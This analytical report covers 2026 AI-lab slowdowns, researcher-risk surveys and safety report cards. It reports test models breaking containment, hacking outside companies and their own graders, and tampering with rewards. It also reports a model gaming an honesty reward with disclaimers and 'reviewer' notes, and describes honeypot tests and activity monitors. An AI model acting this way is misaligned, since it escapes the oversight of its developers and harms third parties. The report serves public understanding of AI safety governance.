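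Anthropic did not offer to stop development. The Executive Brief reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the company's suggestion a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO", Anthropic's planned first sale of shares to the public. Marcus was right that the suggestion required no sacrifice from Anthropic, which in June had only stated a concern.

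On 29 July, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition calling for an international way to do this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI briefly slowed its own development because of its models' behaviour.

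### What went wrong at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Amodei adds that some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

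OpenAI had focused its monitoring too narrowly on its largest RL runs and the models its staff used, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the other work in which models could use tools. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. So the company had controlled its models less tightly when testing their most dangerous skill than when customers used them.

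Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In the three incidents it reported on 30 July, Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because an outside company had accidentally left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, and that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". In August Meta disclosed that one of its unreleased models had also hacked an outside system after a testing company's error.

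Testing, itself a form of caution, caused these accidents. Virologists take a comparable risk when they make a virus more contagious to learn whether it could become so naturally. Testing a model's hacking ability becomes more dangerous as that ability grows, so even a developer that tests as much as before needs stronger containment for each new model.

### OpenAI stops part of its training

OpenAI first responded by stopping its strongest models from running in any research system where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

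A second halt involved Astra, an OpenAI model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The next day it announced that it was pausing any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

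On 18 August OpenAI described both halts and disclosed a third. It was holding its largest planned RL run while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. The hold ended on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. It lasted at least ten days, but OpenAI gave no start date in either announcement. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

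OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its work. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This demand is ongoing, whereas the pause in training was a one-time delay of two weeks.

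Some of the time went into making Astra better behaved, and there is a little evidence that this worked. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added "honeypots", targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. This is not conclusive, because a model that recognized the trap would also have avoided it.

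### Anthropic had paused too

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need one because its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require it. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents. Most RL had resumed by then, so the pause was probably under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said it did not need one. It had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

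Anthropic had slowed some of its work before any public incident. In February its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring Anthropic was creating new reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Also in April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, while product teams stopped developing most new features.

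Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to test whether they matter. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The company doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment illustrates Amodei's argument that a slowdown is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, because researchers can now produce the dangerous behaviour in a laboratory and look for its causes.

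### What Anthropic promised in September and November

By September senior people at both companies were asking for a slower pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that laboratories might have to slow down as AI took over more of the research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing, with a plan in three steps:

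1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

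Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it was working with such evaluators. Evaluators could tell other companies whether a promised slowdown is real, though they don't slow development by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other only if each can see what the other is doing. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate.

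In the second essay, on 30 November, he announced some actions that directly affect development. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It was moving more than 100 technical staff out of RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

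The 14-day wait is a trial of a rule that Amodei wants in law. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement from running without any human involvement. It addresses a gap in testing, since Anthropic's staff were already relying on the unreleased Model 2 in August before it had gone through the full set of tests. But Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and its researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14 days.

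### A delay in training, not in release

Some headlines made the November delay sound as if it affected a model that already existed, when it affected pretraining. Gangwar (2026) explains this in the text of *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, but someone who read only the headline would think Anthropic had held back a model that was about to come out. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly says that training was delayed, but "latest" suggests that the model already existed. Johnson's headline, about a delay for the "latest frontier model", could mislead readers in the same way.

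In November, Anthropic delayed the start of work on a new model, and customers kept everything they had. In one way this is a more demanding kind of caution than holding back a finished model, because an untrained model cannot escape, be stolen or speed up research. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because release dates are public and training schedules usually aren't.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for their reinforcement learning, in which case it would have given up little by starting the next run in January. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public lie. But Archimedes's scenario doesn't require a lie, because Anthropic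 could have sincerely decided to wait at a time when it would lose little by waiting.

### How long were the delays?

The time between releases is one measure for judging the delays. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June and GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later, on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later.

| Halt or delay | Length | Share of the company's release interval |
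|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in RL | 2 weeks | 20% |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | At least 10 days | At least 14% |
| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL | "Several weeks" | 25%, if it lasted three weeks |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 50% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a model for research | 14 days | 17% |
| The wait Amodei proposes for law | 60 to 90 days | 71% to 107% |

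The comparison probably makes the pretraining delay look relatively longer than it should, because companies often release several models based on the same pretraining, so new pretraining runs are likely to be further apart than releases. The proposed law in the last row would be much stricter than Anthropic's own experiment. At the current pace, a 90-day wait would keep a model out of capabilities research until its successor was ready.

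Amodei prefers to compare the six weeks with Anthropic's lead, and by that measure the delay was a serious sacrifice. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, and all of it if the lead were less than a month, as CA23 believes.

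The delay looks much smaller when compared with the speed of progress. A developer that loses six weeks in a year but works 13 percent faster still gets as much done as it used to in a full year. Amodei thinks that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, so the delay has probably not cancelled out the acceleration that he gave as a reason for slowing down. Anthropic became more cautious in absolute terms in 2026, but it may not have become more cautious relative to the danger.

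### Is it too short?

Lifland has tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

- The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect.
- A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4.
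- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5.

These are medians from very uncertain distributions. The first is low because Anthropic delayed only one training run while its research continued. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them in January. The wait between models is shorter but gains more time, because it affects research directly and applies again with every new model.

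Häggström's simpler calculation assumes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop them. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in fog near a cliff, but now thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Anthropic replies that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also called the 14-day wait a small first step. This doesn't really answer the critics, because a delay that is large for the company can still be almost worthless for safety. Amodei compares the delay with what Anthropic can tolerate losing, while Lifland and Häggström compare it with what safety requires.

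### Can one company, or one country, do it?

The American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should use an early pause to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

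Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but he would keep restrictions on selling it advanced chips. He thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes careful work can make the danger "very small". Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. This is their most important disagreement, and evidence from current models can't easily settle it.

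They also differ about method. Amodei would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Such a limit doesn't depend on judging how dangerous a model is, which Anthropic says became harder as its models improved.

Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position is based on expected outcomes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with an example in which AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60 percent chance if someone else does, so Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone. That argument is weaker against a delay that leaves Anthropic ahead, and Anthropic could probably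 have waited longer than 14 days without losing its lead.

Amodei also expects a careful leader to improve its rivals, in what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies become interested. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not justify the second if even the best practices are inadequate.

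### Was it good for business?

Other critics suspect that pacing helps Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compares the proposal to a moat because it would protect the companies already in front.

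The suspicion is reasonable for the proposed laws, since a general speed limit could make it harder to catch the leader. It is much less convincing for a delay that Anthropic takes alone, which shortens its lead. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors may have liked the prospect of favourable regulation or thought six weeks too short to matter, but one morning's trading is not enough evidence to tell which.

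David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks thinks that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of official approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He agrees with Häggström on one point, that a company needs no permission to stop work it believes is dangerous.

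Amodei has two answers. In September he noted that some useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law is probably the main obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In November he wrote that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone isn't enough. His September essay contains a good reason for this view, since he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay that, and Tan's model implies that a penalty deters a company less when the company can't pay it.

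### Other developers and the White House

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay within hours, by Trent's account, and employees of Google and Meta had signed the July petition. But a laboratory can endorse an essay without giving anything up, and it can agree that everybody should slow down while waiting for the others to start. Meta's hacking incident was the same kind of warning that OpenAI and Anthropic had received, but only the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic have known dates and lengths.

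Chinese developers have less reason to follow, because they are behind and an American delay gives them a chance to catch up. Amodei mentions only one step between the two governments, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House moved to set up in September. It might help contain an accident and could lead to further cooperation, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

The American government has also endorsed part of Amodei's plan. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The accord does not seem to have made such evaluators compulsory, since Amodei asks Congress in the same essay to require them by law. If every frontier company admitted evaluators, each could learn whether its rivals were keeping to a slowdown. The signatories of the July petition lacked this information.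 OpenAI said it would soon publish proposals that combine joint action by laboratories with supporting government measures.

### Why did they slow down when they did?

OpenAI attributed its August halts to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and the dates help separate the two causes. It stopped RL for two weeks because of the incident, and stopped some of the work on Astra because of test results, within a day of reaching a conclusion about them. The second halt is close to what would be expected if developers become more cautious as dangerous capabilities approach, since the evidence came from tests and Astra had harmed nobody. But OpenAI had already written that Critical ability would require a halt. It also reached its conclusion just after its models' behavior had publicly embarrassed it, and might have judged the same results less serious in June.

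Anthropic's conduct is a better test, because it had strong evidence of dangerous capability months before the incident. When Claude Mythos Preview proved exceptionally good at hacking, Anthropic restricted its release and strengthened security, and in April it spent a month repairing its RL environments. But it did not pause risky training until after the July incidents, when a break-in had already occurred. It discovered those incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

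Outside pressure explains the timing of the August halts less well. Nobody ordered them, and the government's one earlier intervention, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, had not slowed training at any laboratory. But lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself.

The November delay is harder to explain. Amodei attributes it to a higher standard for Anthropic's next generation of models, and denies that any incident led to it. If he is right, it is the clearest case in 2026 of a laboratory slowing down before a danger appeared. But the Hugging Face attack had helped convince him that pacing was necessary, and he had urged every company to act as if it had been the one attacked. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading and shortly before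 a new Congress was due to meet, when calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Anthropic also chose a delay that it could manage. The January start date will be a more informative test. If the alignment and security work is not finished by then, the company will have to decide whether to wait again while its rivals carry on.

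## Did worry among researchers make the AI industry more careful?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' computers. Many AI researchers, including some at these companies, had feared much worse for years. If their worry made the industry more careful, we would expect companies to have changed course when worried employees spoke up or left, without waiting for an accident.

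### Has worry grown?

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In one question, respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for that outcome has not moved:

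| Year | Conferences and journals covered | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5 percent, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other respondents estimated the chance of extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was higher, at 10 percent, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so such figures are clearly rough.

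Even so, 5 percent is more than 16,000 times the three-in-a-million risk at which Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped the atomic bomb project. The comparison isn't exact, because Compton was judging a single test and the survey covers all future AI. But most of the researchers surveyed presumably kept working in AI after giving their answers.

Respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner, but they did not come to think that danger from it was more likely. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a year later they gave the same odds for 2047.

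### Changed minds or changed respondents?

AI Impacts emailed its 2023 survey to 18,459 working addresses, and only 15 percent of the recipients responded. Worried people might have been more likely to respond, but Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. By contrast, among the self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent.

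The surveys cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, because AI Impacts did not track the same people across surveys. Veterans may have become more worried while calmer newcomers joined the field. Respondents' tendency to round their answers can also hide a shift. If 40 percent of respondents answer below 5 percent, 20 percent answer exactly 5 percent, and 40 percent answer above it, nearly a tenth of all respondents could move from the lowest group to the highest and the median would still be 5 percent.

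There is little newer evidence. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from that November, still uses the 2023 figures. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 50 percent more people in 2025 than the 2023 survey had, but only 4 percent of those they contacted responded. In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining power and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

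Finding out whether people have changed their minds requires asking the same people at least twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that does this, but the panel began only in 2025.

If researchers' worry stayed about the same from 2016 to 2023, it cannot explain why laboratories held models back in 2019 and rushed to release them in 2023. But these surveys cover the whole field, and the researchers who work at a laboratory are best placed to influence it.

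### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years.

Keeping this promise would have been a serious form of caution, because computers running alignment experiments cannot train products at the same time. But OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, which would be only 2 percent of its total if that total later grew tenfold.

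Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing 20 percent. The company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

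Within two weeks of the resignations, OpenAI's board formed a safety committee, and that September the company said the committee could delay releases. Journalists also revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from these agreements. This made it easier for others to speak out, but it did not give alignment researchers the computing power they lacked.

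OpenAI did devote a lot of computing power to safety two years later, after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a share of a different total from the one in OpenAI's earlier promise to its alignment team, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI provided the computing power for monitoring soon after an accident, whereas it had failed to keep the earlier promise when nothing had yet gone wrong.

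### What did the employees' letter ask for?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories wanted this work done so that slowing down would become an option, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the statement.

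Signing the statement carried little risk, because it committed nobody to anything and junior employees could see that their superiors supported it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. On the scale used in this report, the statement counts as a stated concern.

The statement may still have been useful. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky described, people stayed in their seats because everyone else looked calm. More than a thousand signatures made it hard for anyone at a laboratory to think they were alone in worrying. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate, without waiting for the government.

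Altman spoke publicly about the need for a slowdown the day after *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter, and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. But Altman was describing conversations he had already had with officials. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results when it halted some of its work in August.

### A resignation from Anthropic

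Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years as a researcher there, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Unlike the signatories of the letter, Coxon made a large personal sacrifice, giving up his equity in Anthropic roughly two months before its shares began trading.

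Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, so two people at the same company could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to keep working there. A worried researcher may reasonably think that leaving would only hand the work to somebody less careful.

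Coxon drew enormous attention to the danger and may have hurried the companies along, but there is little sign that he changed their plans. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days, on 12 September, though he cited faster progress and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. Soon afterwards, news broke that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test models before release. Those talks had started before Coxon resigned. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had proposed a body like the one that oversees American brokerage firms.

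### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It did not say what the information was. It later called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

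*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports a different account from the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

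Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to reduce a risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make OpenAI less careful, because other employees may now hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

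Employees' freedom to speak matters more as companies bring in outsiders to check their work, because auditors will learn more if employees feel free to explain the documents. In December the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

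### Do the worried people leave?

A laboratory's staff can become less cautious when worried people leave, and OpenAI lost many of them in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Some of the worried researchers who left OpenAI went to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work. Such moves did not make the industry less worried overall, though they may have widened the difference between the two companies. Some of OpenAI's leaders were also worried. Pachocki, who became chief scientist when Sutskever left, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and called for safety limits in September 2026.

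Nobody has published a count of worried employees over time, so the overall effect of these departures is unknown. Rivalry between companies probably explains more of the industry's conduct than the departures do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that people inside the laboratories "feel really trapped in this race". Many staff at their companies were worried, but worry alone could not stop a competitor from overtaking them.

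### Report cards for AI companies

Since 2024 the Future of Life Institute has published a regular comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute also organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so it is not a neutral observer, but it leaves the grading to an outside panel. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the process worked as follows:

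1. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that companies could choose to answer.
2. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.
3. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain.
4. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' assessments.

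Six companies have appeared in every edition, including China's Z.ai, which used to be called Zhipu AI:

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
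| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average grade rose during 2025 and then slipped, mostly because of xAI. Small changes mean little because the indicators and some of the experts changed between editions. The best overall grade in 2026 was Anthropic's C+. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

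This edition is also the third-party review reported in stories such as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One of them, Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The general finding is right, although Google DeepMind's first framework already allowed it to take other measures instead of pausing.

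The scores hardly reflect this finding. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general commitment to stop, but its overall score fell by only 0.01, and its B- for safety frameworks was still the highest of any company. If the six domains count equally, losing a full letter grade in one domain lowers the overall score by about 0.17. A company can therefore withdraw its most demanding promise and make up the lost points by publishing more information.

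### What the grades miss

The experts can grade a published policy more easily than what happens inside a company. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms its contractors used. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. The institute had published three editions of the index since the failure began, and Anthropic came first in all of them. The summer 2026 grades also came too early to reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the halts in training that followed.

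The experts also judge companies against fixed standards, regardless of what their models can do. Anthropic had a C+ in July 2025, two months after it first released a model that it thought might help people make biological weapons. It had a C+ again a year later, after Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. If the same grade means about the same precautions, Anthropic became less cautious over that year relative to what its models could do.

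The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish, measures only how much developers disclose. A developer gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, for instance about its training data, computing power and ways of reducing risk. Ten companies averaged 37 points in October 2023, fourteen averaged 58 in May 2024, and thirteen averaged about 40 in December 2025.

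Part of the rise came from the researchers' decision in 2024 to start asking companies to submit information themselves. They revised the list of indicators for 2025, so the later fall is also hard to interpret. The index also measures only openness, so a company can earn a point for clearly describing a poor practice, and a secretive company may take precautions that earn it nothing.

### Less time for testing

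How long a company tests a model before release is a closer measure of its conduct. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The *Washington Post* reported that the company compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week in May 2024. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

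OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, since fifty people can do 1,000 hours of testing in half a working week. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways around the filters on Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The figures for OpenAI come mostly from unnamed people and cover different kinds of tests, so they suggest a trend but don't measure it precisely.

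The range of tests matters too. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company's new framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions with extra training for a particular purpose, Fortune reported. Such training can bring out abilities that the original model rarely shows. A few months later, OpenAI did more than the framework required when it trained a copy of its open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original.

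Automation cannot shorten every test. Developers can run thousands of short tasks at once, but they have to wait two weeks to see what an agent does after working alone for that long. As models work for longer without help, developers need more calendar time to test them as thoroughly as before.
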